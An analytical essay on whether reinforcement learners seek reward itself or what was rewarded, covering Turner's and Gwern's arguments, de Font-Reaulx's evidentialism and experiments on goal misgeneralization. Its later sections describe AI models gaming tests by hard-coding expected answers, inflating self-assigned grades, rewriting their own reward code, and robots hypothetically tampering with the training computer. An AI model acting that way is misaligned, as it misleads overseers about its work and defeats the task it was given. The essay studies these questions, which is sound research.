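In Garson's interpretation, the rat wanted sugar water, and nausea ended that desire. Neither pleasure nor relief from nausea had to be part of what the rat wanted. The timing also fits Dickinson's theory well, because the association existed before the second taste, but the rat kept valuing the sugar water until it felt ill.

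An inferential hedonist can also explain all of these observations. Perhaps the rat only ever wanted pleasure and believed that sugar water would provide it. The rat would then have learned from the second taste that this belief was false, and given up a means that no longer worked. Garson accepts this point, which he credits to the philosopher Chandra Sripada. He argues that Dickinson's theory supports at least one of the two forms of hedonism, and that it supports reinforcement hedonism because there are independent reasons to reject inferential hedonism.

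The experiment shows that a bad experience can remove a goal, which both theories already predicted, so it is much less important than it first appears. The choice between the theories depends on the independent reasons, which Garson draws mainly from an argument by Sober and Wilson.

### What sort of parent natural selection would build

Sober and Wilson begin from the fact that human children need many years of care, so natural selection must have produced parents who wanted to provide it. It could have done this in at least two ways. It could have given parents a terminal desire for their children's welfare, or a terminal desire only for their own pleasure, along with a tendency to feel good when their children did well and bad when they did badly. Sober and Wilson think ancestral populations could probably have produced either design. They also think neither should use more energy than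 the other, since both work through beliefs and desires and differ only in what the desires are about. But they argue that parents with the altruistic design would look after their children more reliably, so evolution is more likely to have produced it.

Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, distinguishes four arguments for this difference in reliability and rejects them all. The first is that a hedonistic parent has to feel distress on learning that a child is in trouble, and sometimes won't. Stich answers that fear has the same weakness. Evolution could have given us a terminal desire to take protective action whenever we believe we are in danger, but it gave us fear instead, which works well enough.

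The second argument is that the feelings must also be strong enough. The pleasure of seeing a child thrive has to exceed the pleasure of eating chocolate ice cream, which may take some tricky engineering. Fear needs similar engineering, because a tiger on the path must frighten us much more than the prospect of stubbing a toe while running away. Stich credits the philosopher Edouard Machery with the point that altruistic parents need some engineering too, because their concern for the child must usually outweigh their other terminal desires.

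Third, Sober and Wilson argue that a parent with both kinds of motive would have a backup if one of them failed. But backups use resources, and organisms often evolve without them. Humans, for example, have only one heart and one liver.

Stich takes the fourth argument much more seriously. A hedonistic mother helps her child because she believes that she will feel bad if she doesn't. Like any ordinary belief, this one could change. She might help several times and feel no better, or a theory might convince her that helping won't make her feel better. She would then lose her desire to help, and the child might die. According to Sober and Wilson, the desire would be safe only if she were "trapped by an unalterable illusion". A mother who wants her child to do well for its own sake doesn't need the belief, so losing it wouldn't stop her from caring.

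Stich replies that evolution could have made the illusion unalterable. He calls a state sub-doxastic if it works like a belief in some ways but hardly responds to other beliefs or to evidence. Noam Chomsky and his followers hold that we produce sentences using grammatical rules of this kind, and that a speaker with mistaken opinions about those rules goes on speaking as before. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke propose that young children have innate assumptions about physical objects, which continue to affect their judgements after they have learned better theories. If the mother's assumption that helping will spare her pain is of this type, evidence is unlikely to change it, and she will be as reliable as the altruist although all she ultimately wants is to feel good.

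Garson answers that the hedonistic design would still be slightly less reliable because it has more parts. For instance, a mutation might prevent the sub-doxastic state from developing, and even a tiny difference in fitness can matter over enough time. He regards the argument as strong but defeasible evidence for altruism. However, counting parts is a crude way to estimate reliability. The altruistic mother's terminal desire also has to develop properly, and nobody has measured how often either design would fail. Stich's conclusion is safer because he claims only that Sober and Wilson's argument doesn't rule out the possibility that parents are hedonists.

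It is also unclear how to classify the mother. Stich says that her desire to help is naturally called instrumental, since she has it only because of its supposed connection with her own pleasure. But he distinguishes sub-doxastic states from beliefs, and by Garson's definition a desire is instrumental only if the agent has it solely because of a *belief*. Read strictly, that definition makes the hedonistic mother's desire to help terminal, so she is an altruist. Garson leaves open how broadly to understand belief, so his definition doesn't settle the case. The same problem arises with the robot, whose learned values influence its choices but need not respond to anything except further training.

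Stich (2013), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, later said that it may be premature to look for an evolutionary explanation, since it is far from clear that altruistic terminal desires exist. This weakens the case for reinforcement hedonism as a theory about people, because Garson needs independent grounds for rejecting inferential hedonism, and the ones he stresses most are in dispute. We can still find the gap in Slote's argument, because that requires only the distinction between the two theories, which doesn't depend on those grounds.

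Garson thinks Sober and Wilson's argument can't easily be extended to reinforcement hedonism. The two designs they compare use the same psychological machinery and differ only in what parents want, so Sober and Wilson could assume that both need the same amount of energy. Reinforcement hedonism is a theory about the machinery itself, and nobody knows how much energy a rival mechanism for maintaining desires would use.

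He is right about the energy, but the point about reliability still has some force. If reinforcement hedonism is true, a father who gets no pleasure from his daughter's welfare, even from imagining it, will eventually stop caring about it. The danger to her depends on how long that takes. She is in serious trouble if his concern fades in a week, but much less so if it takes forty years, because she will have grown up by then. The speed of extinction matters just as much for the robot, and we can calculate it in the robot's case.

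### Cutting the robot off from its charger

Suppose the robot has learned to drive to a charger when its battery runs low. Charging earns no reward, but a charged robot can put the next can in the bin, which earns a reward of 1. If we treat the rest of that job as a single step and use a discount factor of 0.9, the charger has a learned value of 0.9. The robot goes there because no other option has a higher value.

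Now suppose the charger breaks, so that visiting it no longer leads to any reward. We can apply Slote's test and see whether the charger keeps its value. With each visit, the training process changes the value by the step size multiplied by the prediction error:

> new value = old value + step size × (what the visit led to − old value)

The visit now leads to nothing, so the error on the first visit is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. With a step size of 0.5, the value falls from 0.9 to 0.45. On the second visit, the error is −0.45 and the value falls to 0.225. Each further visit halves the value, and after seven visits it is about 0.007. If the engineers have frozen the weights, the step size is effectively 0, and the value stays at 0.9 however often the robot drives to the broken charger.

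| Robot | Before the first visit | After one visit | After two visits | After seven visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still learning, step size 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.225 | about 0.007 |
| Frozen | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The charger's value falls only when the robot visits it, just as the rat lost interest in sugar water only after tasting it again. Extinction may therefore stop early if the robot always chooses the option with the highest value. Suppose the robot could also wait by the door, which has a value of 0.3. After two visits, the charger's value has fallen to 0.225, so the robot stops going and the value stays there. If someone then locked the robot in a room where everything else had a value below 0.225, it would start driving to the charger again.

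A robot that plans with R-Max could behave differently. If an engineer corrected its table of what each action leads to, so that the charger appeared as broken, the algorithm would calculate a value of 0 before the robot made a single visit. Similarly, someone who wants to go to a surgery to see a dentist stops wanting to go when she learns that it has closed. She doesn't have to find the door locked seven times first, because her desire depended on the belief that she could see a dentist there. The learner that has to keep visiting the charger shows functional dependence, but its behaviour gives us no reason to think that it goes there because it believes that charging leads to reward.

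For a robot that is still learning, Slote's test gives the result we would expect from the argument about reward. The robot eventually stops driving to the charger if doing so no longer leads to reward. It also eventually stops putting trash in the bin after the technician unplugs the sensor cable, because the value of releasing a can falls. We therefore can't use the test to determine whether the robot wants trash in the bin for its own sake and the charger only as a means, because both behaviors would lose their value whatever the robot wanted.

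By contrast, none of the frozen robot's learned values can fall, so all its goals are functionally autonomous. If autonomy made a goal terminal, having trash in the bin would be a terminal goal, but so would visiting the charger, opening the closet door and anything else with a learned value. The retired sailor's longing looked like a terminal desire partly because it persisted when most of his other habits changed with his circumstances. The robot's values no longer change, so a goal's persistence is very weak evidence that it is terminal.

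Between these extremes, the result depends on the step size. If it is 0.001, the charger is still worth about 0.81 after a hundred fruitless visits and about 0.33 after a thousand. Someone who watched the robot for a week might agree with Allport that its interest in the charger had become autonomous, while someone who watched the same robot for a year might agree with Slote.

The step size also gives us a reason to deny that functional dependence on reward makes a goal instrumental. Suppose the engineers set the step size to zero while the robot is halfway across the room to the charger. A moment earlier, its interest in the charger would have died out without reward, and now it never will. But its weights are the same as before, it receives the same camera images, and it continues along the same path. If dependence on reward made the robot's goals instrumental, this change would have turned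 all of them into terminal goals without changing how the robot chooses its next move.

A defender of Slote could reply that the freeze changes how the robot's goals would respond to future experience. It does, and this matters to the engineers. If rewards stop by accident, a robot that is still learning may lose interest in trash within days, whereas a frozen robot will go on collecting it and will also keep any mistaken goals it picked up in training. But this is a difference in how long the goals last. To find out what the robot wants as it crosses the room, we would have to look at what its policy responds to.

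## The claim that reward shapes an agent's thinking without being its target

What a policy responds to depends partly on what was happening inside it when earlier rewards arrived. Alex Turner builds on this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He says that while writing his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, he still believed trained agents try to maximize reward. By 2022 he had come to think that reward builds an agent's habits of thought, usually without becoming its goal.

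### Two ways to go for pizza

Suppose you go for pizza with friends after work because you think it will be fun to see them and the pizza shop is nearby. You take out your wallet because you have just ordered, and you raise a slice to your mouth because you are hungry. You take a bite, the taste triggers reward in your brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite. None of these thoughts was about reward. After many such evenings, you will be more inclined to see your friends and walk into pizza shops, but nothing has yet made you care about reward.

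In Turner's other version, you eat the same pizza, but you go into the shop because you tell yourself the pizza will be very rewarding. Thinking about reward did help bring the reward about, so credit assignment strengthens that way of thinking. If this goes on, you will do more and more things because you expect reward from them. Turner calls this a path to becoming a reward optimizer, an agent that reliably chooses reward over having the task done when it can have only one. He adds that you would still have had some ordinary thoughts about where the shop was, and these would get some of the credit too.

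Both versions contain the same action and the same reward, so a record of actions and rewards can't tell us which motive is growing.

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which makes people think of pleasure, with "cognition-updater". He gives the example of an agent whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. While the agent is putting trash away, its network is processing images of trash and cans, so the button strengthens rules such as grabbing any trash in the centre of the camera's view. If the agent later discovers what the button does, it could press the button itself. But this would only make it more likely to press the button again, which is of no use to an agent that wants trash in cans.

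The argument has five steps:

1. After a reward, credit assignment strengthens the computations that led to the action.
2. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the agent had such thoughts and acted on them.
3. Early in training, the agent's computations concern things like trash and bins, and none of them concern reward.
4. Early rewards therefore build dispositions directed at things like trash.
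5. By the time the agent understands reward, these dispositions are making its choices, and they give it no reason to seek reward for itself.

### From the cause of an update to a goal

Turner can accept what happened when the technician unplugged the cable. On his account, reward causes every update, and the robot gets no reward for trash that produces no signal. But he rejects the inference that a disposition aims at whatever caused it.

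This inference is the fourth step in the argument that only reward can be terminal. That step counts a learned goal as terminal only if training selected for it in its own right. Even if training kept the robot's habit of binning trash only as a means to reward, nothing in the robot treats the trash as a means to reward if the habit involved no computation about reward. Turner also rejects the premise that agents aim at whatever training selects for. He sometimes also disputes the third step, claiming that selection for reward is equally selection for its necessary and sufficient conditions, but the pizza case doesn't depend on that claim.

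Like the reply based on evolution, which Turner also uses, this reply means giving up the etiological test. But the example of parents showed only that the inference from selection to desire can fail, whereas the pizza case explains how it could fail even in an agent that receives reward every few minutes and can detect it.

To refute the inference, Turner needs to claim only that a trained agent *might* not seek reward. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* restates his view in this narrower form, saying that running a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize the reward function. Turner himself goes further and predicts that reward will not be a trained agent's primary goal, and most of his critics attack that prediction.

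A comment on the same essay points out that "maximizing reward" could mean either achieving the rewarded condition or increasing the reward signal, which a robot might do by reprogramming the training computer.

The essay also gives an example of a learner that doesn't value what causes its updates. Aliens train a captive human to predict alien text, and after each wrong answer they operate on her brain to make the right answer more likely. Her score determines every operation, but she has no reason to value a high score for itself. She might still cheat to stop the operations, by reading the answers off a card the aliens left lying around. The comparison is imperfect, as the comment points out, because she had values of her own before the training began, while the robot had none.

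### What one update can strengthen

We can check the second step of Turner's argument with the policy-gradient rule. Suppose the robot's score for releasing a can is now the sum of two terms:

> score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here x₁ is 1 if the camera shows a bin below the gripper, x₂ is 1 if some part of the network predicts reward, and each is 0 otherwise. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each feature affects the choice. Both start at 0, and the score for holding on to the can stays at 0, so the probability of releasing is 0.5. With a step size of 0.4, a baseline of 0.5 and a reward of 1, the rule changes each weight by

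> 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) × x = 0.1x

If the robot sees the bin but doesn't predict reward, as in the first version of the pizza case, w₁ rises to 0.1 and w₂ stays at 0. If it also predicts reward, both weights rise to 0.1, and the prediction begins to influence what it does. The reward of 1 is a multiplier in both calculations, but it strengthens reliance on predicted reward only if the robot was predicting reward.

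Most policies are deeper than this. In November 2022, Turner corrected the essay's claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, which he now says isn't true in general. Reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, and training may build new computations in the process.

To see why, suppose that x₂ is the output of a unit inside the network, equal to v times some feature of the camera image. The feature is present, with a value of 1, but v is 0, so the unit outputs 0. If w₂ starts at 0.5, the same reward changes v by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.05. The unit now responds to the image, although it contributed nothing to the action. Without such changes, a network that starts with random weights would never learn to recognize a can.

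The second step is therefore false if it means that training can strengthen only what is already active. Turner claims instead that networks more easily learn computations similar to the ones they already perform. For example, someone who already runs away from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run away from large furry animals in general. This is plausible, but it implies only that other computations are harder to learn, not that they can't be learned. Still, the correction doesn't suggest that new computations will tend to be about reward. The unit that became active was responding to the camera image, and in the simplest setup the policy receives no other input.

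Butlin makes a related point in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, while discussing whether AI systems could have experiences that feel good or bad. In model-free training, the reward arrives too late to affect how an ordinary feedforward network processes the input that led to it. One exception Butlin allows is algorithm distillation, a method in which the network reads a history that includes its earlier rewards, so it can connect them with what it did and act differently as a result.

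### Rewards that the agent never tries

Some theorems seem to show that reinforcement learning must produce reward maximizers. In value iteration, for example, high values spread back from a rewarding state, much as in Q-learning, until the agent follows them there from any starting point. Turner objects that if this guarantee applied to people, they would become addicts. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would eventually spread to your living room, and you would have to set off to get it.

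This doesn't happen, because the theorems assume that the learner explores thoroughly, and real learners don't. A robot that tried every action would soon drive off a balcony. Rewards the robot has never received also don't change its policy, so a large reward for tampering with the training computer has no effect until the robot tampers with it.

But if the robot bumps into the button by accident, training will make it more likely to press the button again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do. He compares this to keeping cocaine away from children until they understand addiction. The advice is sensible, but it shows that his prediction depends on the order in which the agent learns things.

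Turner expects an agent that does understand the button to avoid it. In one of his examples, an agent has learned to value raspberries, which earn a reward of 1 each, and then finds a maze containing a blueberry that earns 100. The agent stays out of the maze because it foresees that eating the blueberry would make it start to seek blueberries and so collect fewer raspberries. Turner thinks people similarly avoid addictive drugs because they care about things like their dogs and can see that the drugs would make them stop caring.

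Critics find this agent implausible because if it can predict how the reward would change it, it can also predict the reward, and so should go and get the blueberry. That depends on how the agent evaluates its plans. As *Reward Function Design* explains, agents that learn both a policy and a value function usually judge complex plans by the learned value function, not the real reward function. Training makes the value function approximate reward, but the two can differ in unfamiliar situations.

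Suppose the robot compares putting a can in the bin, which would earn a reward of 1, with reprogramming the training computer, which would earn 100. Its value function gives the first plan 0.9 because the robot has often been rewarded after putting cans in bins. It gives the second plan 0 because nothing the robot did near the computer was ever followed by reward. The robot chooses the bin, even if another part of the network could have predicted the reward of 100.

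This defence works only for some designs. If the algorithm also updates the value function using rewards that the agent's model predicts, the value of reprogramming the computer will rise before the robot has touched it. If the planner adds up predicted rewards directly, the robot will choose to tamper as soon as its model includes the computer.

### Agents that plan for reward

The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would maximize reward and take control of its own reward signal, but he doubts that any practical form of training leads towards it. In September 2023 he added a note saying the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't use a model to predict what will happen next. In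 the essay itself, he says the main lessons probably apply more widely, although the setup will affect which values an agent acquires.

The essayist Gwern argues that the exceptions cover a broad range of algorithms. He and Turner have disputed the case of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. It searches possible continuations of a game and uses a trained network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. Turner thinks so much of its skill comes from the network that the program as a whole need not be optimizing reward. The network may have learned to value winning, capturing pieces, or something stranger.

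Gwern replies that further search corrects such errors. A program that overvalues captures will discover lines of play in which capturing a piece loses the game. If it could search every line to the end, only the results would count. He points out that such programs would give up pieces or territory when ahead to make victory more certain, because a narrow win earned the same reward as a large one.

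Gwern is right that a long enough search would eliminate a mistaken preference for capturing stones, but this doesn't show that AlphaZero aims at the reward number. The rules of Go are part of the program's simulation, so in its search a won game and a reward of 1 always occur together. It can't consider a plan in which it loses the game and alters the record of the result. AIXI's hypotheses would cover its own reward channel, so it could consider such a plan. Whether a planner tries to bring about the rewarded condition or the reward signal depends on whether its model allows one to occur without the other.

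Gwern's other argument is a more serious objection to Turner's position because it applies even to model-free training. An engineer uses a policy-gradient method to train a simple network, with no inputs or memory, on a machine with two levers. Only the left lever gives reward, and the network learns to pull it. If she then stops the training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one, as Turner's account would lead us to expect.

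Now suppose she trains a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and she occasionally swaps which lever gives reward during training. The best policy is to try the other lever when the rewards stop. After training, she freezes the weights and swaps the levers again. The network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times without reward, then switches to the other. The training algorithm had no model of the levers, but it produced a network that behaves as though it has one and uses past rewards to choose which lever to pull.

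The frozen robot kept driving to its broken charger because its weights could no longer change. A robot with this kind of memory could stop going even with frozen weights. The lever example therefore shows that Turner's argument can fail even when limited to model-free training, since that training can produce an agent that tracks reward. It doesn't show that the network prefers reward to doing its task, because the only task in the example is getting reward.

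### Thoughts that help with every task

An agent may also learn to think about reward because doing so is useful in many situations. Suppose training covers ten tasks, one of which is cleaning, and the agent succeeds a hundred times at each. Training strengthens the habit of looking for bins only during the cleaning task, so at most a hundred times. If the agent also has a habit of working out what will earn reward and doing it, training could strengthen that habit a thousand times. Turner raises this possibility, using the examples of solving mazes and writing sonnets. He replies that training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

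Other habits of thought could be as general as seeking reward. An agent might work out what its instructions require and do that, whether the task is solving a maze or writing a sonnet. If following instructions always earned reward, training would strengthen this habit just as much.

In practice, reward functions have errors. If the robot's bin sensor fires for cups balanced on the rim, a robot that aims at reward will balance cups there and get more reward than one that aims at tidying. Critics argue that an agent that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing actions for their likely reward than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will tend to find reward-seeking policies. They regard the higher score as a strong reason to expect reward-seeking unless someone can explain why training would miss it.

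Turner answers that a higher score explains why training would favour such a policy if it appeared, but not how training would produce it. The robot has to balance some cups before it can learn that doing so is rewarded, and it may come to value balancing cups for its own sake. The critics' case is stronger when the reward contains many different errors, because a separate habit for each error would be a clumsy substitute for predicting reward. It is weaker when errors are rare or always of the same kind. The disagreement is therefore partly about how accurate reward functions are, which neither side can settle by analysing the update rule.

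### Agents that have read about reward

In 2022, Turner considered the objection that an agent might begin by thinking, "If putting trash away will lead to reward, then do it." He replied by imagining an agent that trained in a blue room. He argued that we wouldn't expect it to begin by thinking that putting trash away will make the walls blue, and he saw no more reason to expect it to begin with thoughts about reward.

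This reply is reasonable for a robot with random initial weights, but not for a language model, which has already learned from text what reward is and what people say about machines that seek it. The model may think about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, and if it acts on those thoughts successfully, training will strengthen them. In Turner's terms, it may start in the second version of the pizza case.

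In 2025, Turner withdrew his argument that reward-seeking would come too late to become an agent's main goal, saying he hadn't understood how much language models know before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. One reason is that a model may have read that clever AIs always seek reward, come to regard itself as a clever AI, and behave accordingly. If so, what people have written about AI would partly explain its goal.

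With this concession, the third step of his argument no longer applies to language models. He still objects to the inference from cause to goal, and the concession doesn't affect that objection. A model that can think about reward might still act on thoughts about the user's question, and training would then strengthen those thoughts.

Gwern goes further and holds that reward is the target for both people and language models. He cites reward hacking, in which models get high scores in ways their developers didn't intend. Turner replies that this term covers both specification gaming and reward optimization. A model games its specification if it is supposed to write a program but instead writes out the answers to the tests that will grade it. Reward optimization would mean pursuing reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that calculates it. The robot that balances cups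 on the rim is gaming its specification, but it may not be pursuing reward for its own sake.

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. If a model writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, Turner sees at least four possible explanations:

- It is using "reward" loosely, to mean doing well.
- It is repeating a way of talking about AI that it learned from text.
- It wants reward as a means to some other goal.
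- It wants reward for itself.

Turner's argument has always relied partly on the example of people, who learn from reward and yet seem to care about their friends and their dogs. Some critics say this is weak evidence because human brains do much more than reinforcement learning, so our other goals may come from elsewhere. Others say that people do pursue reward but are bad at it. Most people say they would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them a simulated life full of wonderful experiences. These critics say people refuse because the thought of abandoning their families is so vivid and unpleasant that it outweighs the pleasures they would give up.

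This explanation is possible, but someone who refuses because she loves her family would also find the thought of leaving them vivid and unpleasant. To tell the explanations apart, we would have to find out whether she would still refuse if the thought stopped hurting, for instance if she could take a pill that made her feel fine about going.

In a footnote to the essay, Turner says he thinks most people offered a choice between pizza without pleasure and pleasure without pizza would choose the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. If pleasure is the relevant kind of reward, then most people meet his definition of a reward optimizer where pizza is concerned. He says he doesn't know how pleasure is related to the brain's learning signals, and he thinks pleasure usually motivates people only weakly. But even a weak motive counts, and his example suggests that people can want pizza for the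 sake of pleasure while wanting other things for their own sake.

### Reward as evidence of value

Turner also thinks a reward function is better understood as a schedule for strengthening some dispositions and weakening others. He denies that it normally represents how good different outcomes are. His main example is reward shaping, in which engineers reward intermediate steps to make learning easier. They might give the robot a reward of 0.1 for gripping a can, even though they see no value in gripping a can that never reaches the bin.

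In an intermediate position, the reward signal gives the agent information about what is valuable without being the valuable thing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that some texts on reinforcement learning treat the signal as limited and perhaps distorted information about a "true reward function", which defines the goals people actually have for the agent. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* applies a similar idea to people. On this view, we learn about our own values through the reward signals in our brains, much as we can learn about Harry Potter only through pages and screens.

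The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, develops this into a theory of motivation. He begins with a puzzle about what reward corresponds to in people. Reward should be simple enough to be an innate signal that drives learning, but it should also be what we are ultimately trying to achieve. If reward is the signal we get from things like food and sex, then love and science are only ways of getting more of that signal, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces it. If reward is instead the achievement of acquired goals, such as proving a theorem, we have to explain how we acquired those goals, because learning seems to require a target and the goals were supposed to be that target.

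He solves this by separating the two roles. We learn from reward signals about a hidden quantity that he calls basic value. He compares this with seeing how far away something is. Light from a tree produces a signal in the retina, and the brain uses that signal to represent the tree's distance. The representation is about the distance, not the retina. In the same way, a reward signal can change how much we value something without being what we value.

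In the formal version, an unknown parameter θ determines the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. The agent never observes θ, but it receives signals whose probability depends on θ and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about θ. It then chooses actions by their expected long-term basic value under those beliefs.

For example, the robot might consider it equally likely that a can in the bin has a basic value of 1 or 0. Suppose the sensor fires 80% of the time if the value is 1 and 20% if it is 0. After the robot bins a can and the sensor fires, its probability that binning cans is valuable rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A second signal raises it to about 0.94.

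Now suppose that after the first signal the robot considers rewiring the sensor to fire all the time. It knows that the rewired sensor would fire whether or not cans in bins were valuable, so the new signals would give it no information and the probability would stay at 0.8. De Font-Reaulx thinks a rational agent of this kind wouldn't take over its own reward signal, because it would only be producing misleading evidence about what it wants to know.

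The protection comes from the robot's knowledge of how the sensor works. De Font-Reaulx shows that an agent can also learn basic value without Bayes' rule, by using the signal in the standard prediction-error update. Under standard assumptions, this works if the signal matches each step's basic value on average. But this kind of learner can't tell that a signal is fake. If rewiring the sensor produced a signal of 1, then with a step size of 0.5 the learned value of rewiring would rise from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75, and eventually close to 1. De Font-Reaulx recognizes that systematically misleading signals prevent this kind of learning from working. If basic value depended on healthy eating but the signal responded to sugar, the agent would never learn to eat well.

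People can sometimes correct such errors by reasoning. In one of de Font-Reaulx's examples, someone wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less, without needing another taste or a stomach ache. The robot with only a learned value for each action can't do this, so the theory fits a reflective person much better than the robot. He offers it as an account of natural agents, and accepts that in standard reinforcement learning a single number is both the signal the agent learns from and its target.

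The theory also leaves open what basic value is. It defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that motivates an agent in proportion to its size, and does not require anything in the world to correspond to it. We could explain the behaviour of a man who pursues holiness even if nothing is holy. But then an agent might just as well start with the belief that the signal itself is what has value. No signal could count against this belief, because every signal would be an instance of the value it was supposed to be evidence for. Whether the agent leaves its sensor alone therefore depends on which hypotheses it starts with, and for an artificial agent someone has to choose them.

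De Font-Reaulx says that nothing has terminal or instrumental value "full stop", because every motivational state aims to track expected basic value. This conclusion fits neither Turner's view nor the objection. If it is right, a father's desire for his daughter's recovery reflects his current estimate of how much her recovery matters. He wants it neither as a means to pleasure nor as a terminal goal in the usual sense.

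This may seem to repeat the mistake de Font-Reaulx finds in the view that we seek only reward signals, because it makes the father want his daughter to recover for the sake of basic value. De Font-Reaulx could answer that basic value isn't a further result that the father hopes her recovery will bring about. The father would have no reason to take a pill that produced the same signals while she stayed ill, because the pill would give him no evidence that her illness didn't matter.

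## Experiments that separate wanting reward from wanting what was rewarded

We could learn something about what a father wants by offering him a pill that gave him all the pleasure of his daughter's recovery while she stayed ill. Experiments can offer trained agents a similar choice. Two agents may have identical records of actions and rewards and still seek different things, so an experimenter has to test them where they can get one of those things without the other. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer describes one such test, in which the agent can get reward without completing the task or complete the task without getting reward.

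### A choice that never came up in training

For the robot, we need to separate three things that always went together in training. Suppose it is holding a can in a new room with three places to take it:

| Place | Trash ends up in a bin | Reward signal | Grey walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bin with its sensor cable unplugged, beside a white wall | Yes | No | No |
| A floor pad that sends the signal, beside a white wall | No | Yes | No |
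| An empty corner with grey walls | No | No | Yes |

A robot whose goal is to put trash in bins should go to the bin, and one whose goal is the signal should go to the pad. One that came to depend on the colour of the walls may end up in the corner.

This experiment works only if the robot knows what each place leads to. If it has a camera and no other input, it can't tell that the pad sends a signal, so it might go to the bin even if it wanted reward. We could let it try the pad first, but if it is still learning, the reward will strengthen the habit of going there, whatever it wanted before. Waiting for a goal to die out without reward also changes the agent we are trying to examine. It is better to freeze the weights and supply the information another way. With a language model, a researcher can put it in the prompt, though the model may not believe it or may treat it as a trick.

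Even a robot that always chose the pad might want the signal as a means to something else, such as staying in service. We would need a further experiment to tell whether the signal is a terminal goal.

### Coins, corners and keys

The best-known experiment of this kind separates the rewarded condition from something that always accompanied it in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places that the agent could reach, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

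Such an agent still picks up many coins because they are often on its path. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent could have done slightly better just by avoiding monsters and lava more often, so reaching the coin is weak evidence that an agent seeks it.

More varied training changes what the agent seeks. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more often if its position was random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also reports that when coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to go to coins anywhere in the level.

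These results count against the etiological test. Training selected for getting the coin, and it selected for moving right only because the coin was there. The test therefore counts getting the coin as a terminal goal and moving right as an instrumental one. But when moving right no longer led to the coin, the agent kept moving right and ran past the end. A defender could say that the agent still has the goal of getting coins and is failing at it, as a diseased heart fails at pumping. But then knowing the agent's terminal goal doesn't help us predict where it will go.

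In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent in a maze got a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted reward.

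Sometimes the training history fits more than one goal equally well. The same researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The rewarded object had always been both yellow and a line, so we can't predict from the record of rewards whether the agent would follow colour or shape.

These experiments show that reinforcement learners don't always go where the reward is. But none of them separates the reward signal from the rewarded condition, because touching the coin would have earned reward in the test levels too. The agents also saw only the pixels on the screen, so the experiments provide little evidence about an agent that can represent reward.

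### Giving a model control of its reward

Language models can represent reward, and some experiments have given them control of it. Wireheading means taking over one's own reward signal without doing what it was supposed to reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), models completed a task and then graded their own work. In one condition the grade was the reward, while in the other the prompts and self-grading were the same but the reward depended only on whether the work was right.

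When the self-assigned grade was the reward, the reward rose almost to its maximum while accuracy stayed low. Both groups had to grade themselves, so the link between grade and reward explains much of this inflation. The effect varied by task and was strong in summarization.

This is the faulty-sensor case in a real network, and it supports the claim that updates depend on the reward signal. But it only shows what training strengthened, which may not be a desire for reward. A model that was often rewarded after writing a high grade may just have a habit of writing high grades. To find out whether it wants reward, we would have to tell it that the grade no longer affects its reward and see whether it gives lower grades.

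In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether small forms of cheating would lead a model to tamper with its reward. Their curriculum began with flattering users about politics and went on to altering a checklist that determined the score. In the final stage, the model had access to the code that calculated its own reward. It rewrote this code in well under 1% of trials (8 in 33,000, according to Turner). Turner regards the result as support for his prediction that trained systems don't care about the reward signal itself.

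The result counts against a strong desire to tamper. However, an agent could want reward and still leave the code alone, because it didn't think of editing it or expected someone to notice. It could also seek reward by ordinary means, choosing whichever answer it expected to score best. Turner accepts that experiments on tampering don't test for this. The experiment is evidence about what the model sought after the curriculum. It neither supports nor undermines the etiological test, since rewards for altering a checklist don't make editing the code a terminal goal.

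### Passing the tests

Models that hard-code the expected answers to programming tests instead of writing a working program seem to provide much stronger evidence, because they clearly aren't doing what the user wanted.

But this separates what the user wanted from what was rewarded, which was passing the tests. Passing the tests and the reward signal still went together, so a model that wanted the tests to pass would write the same code as one that wanted high reward. Turner, commenting as TurnTrout, made this point about an earlier set of results, noting that the model aimed to pass the tests but never stated that it wanted to pass them in order to raise the reward signal.

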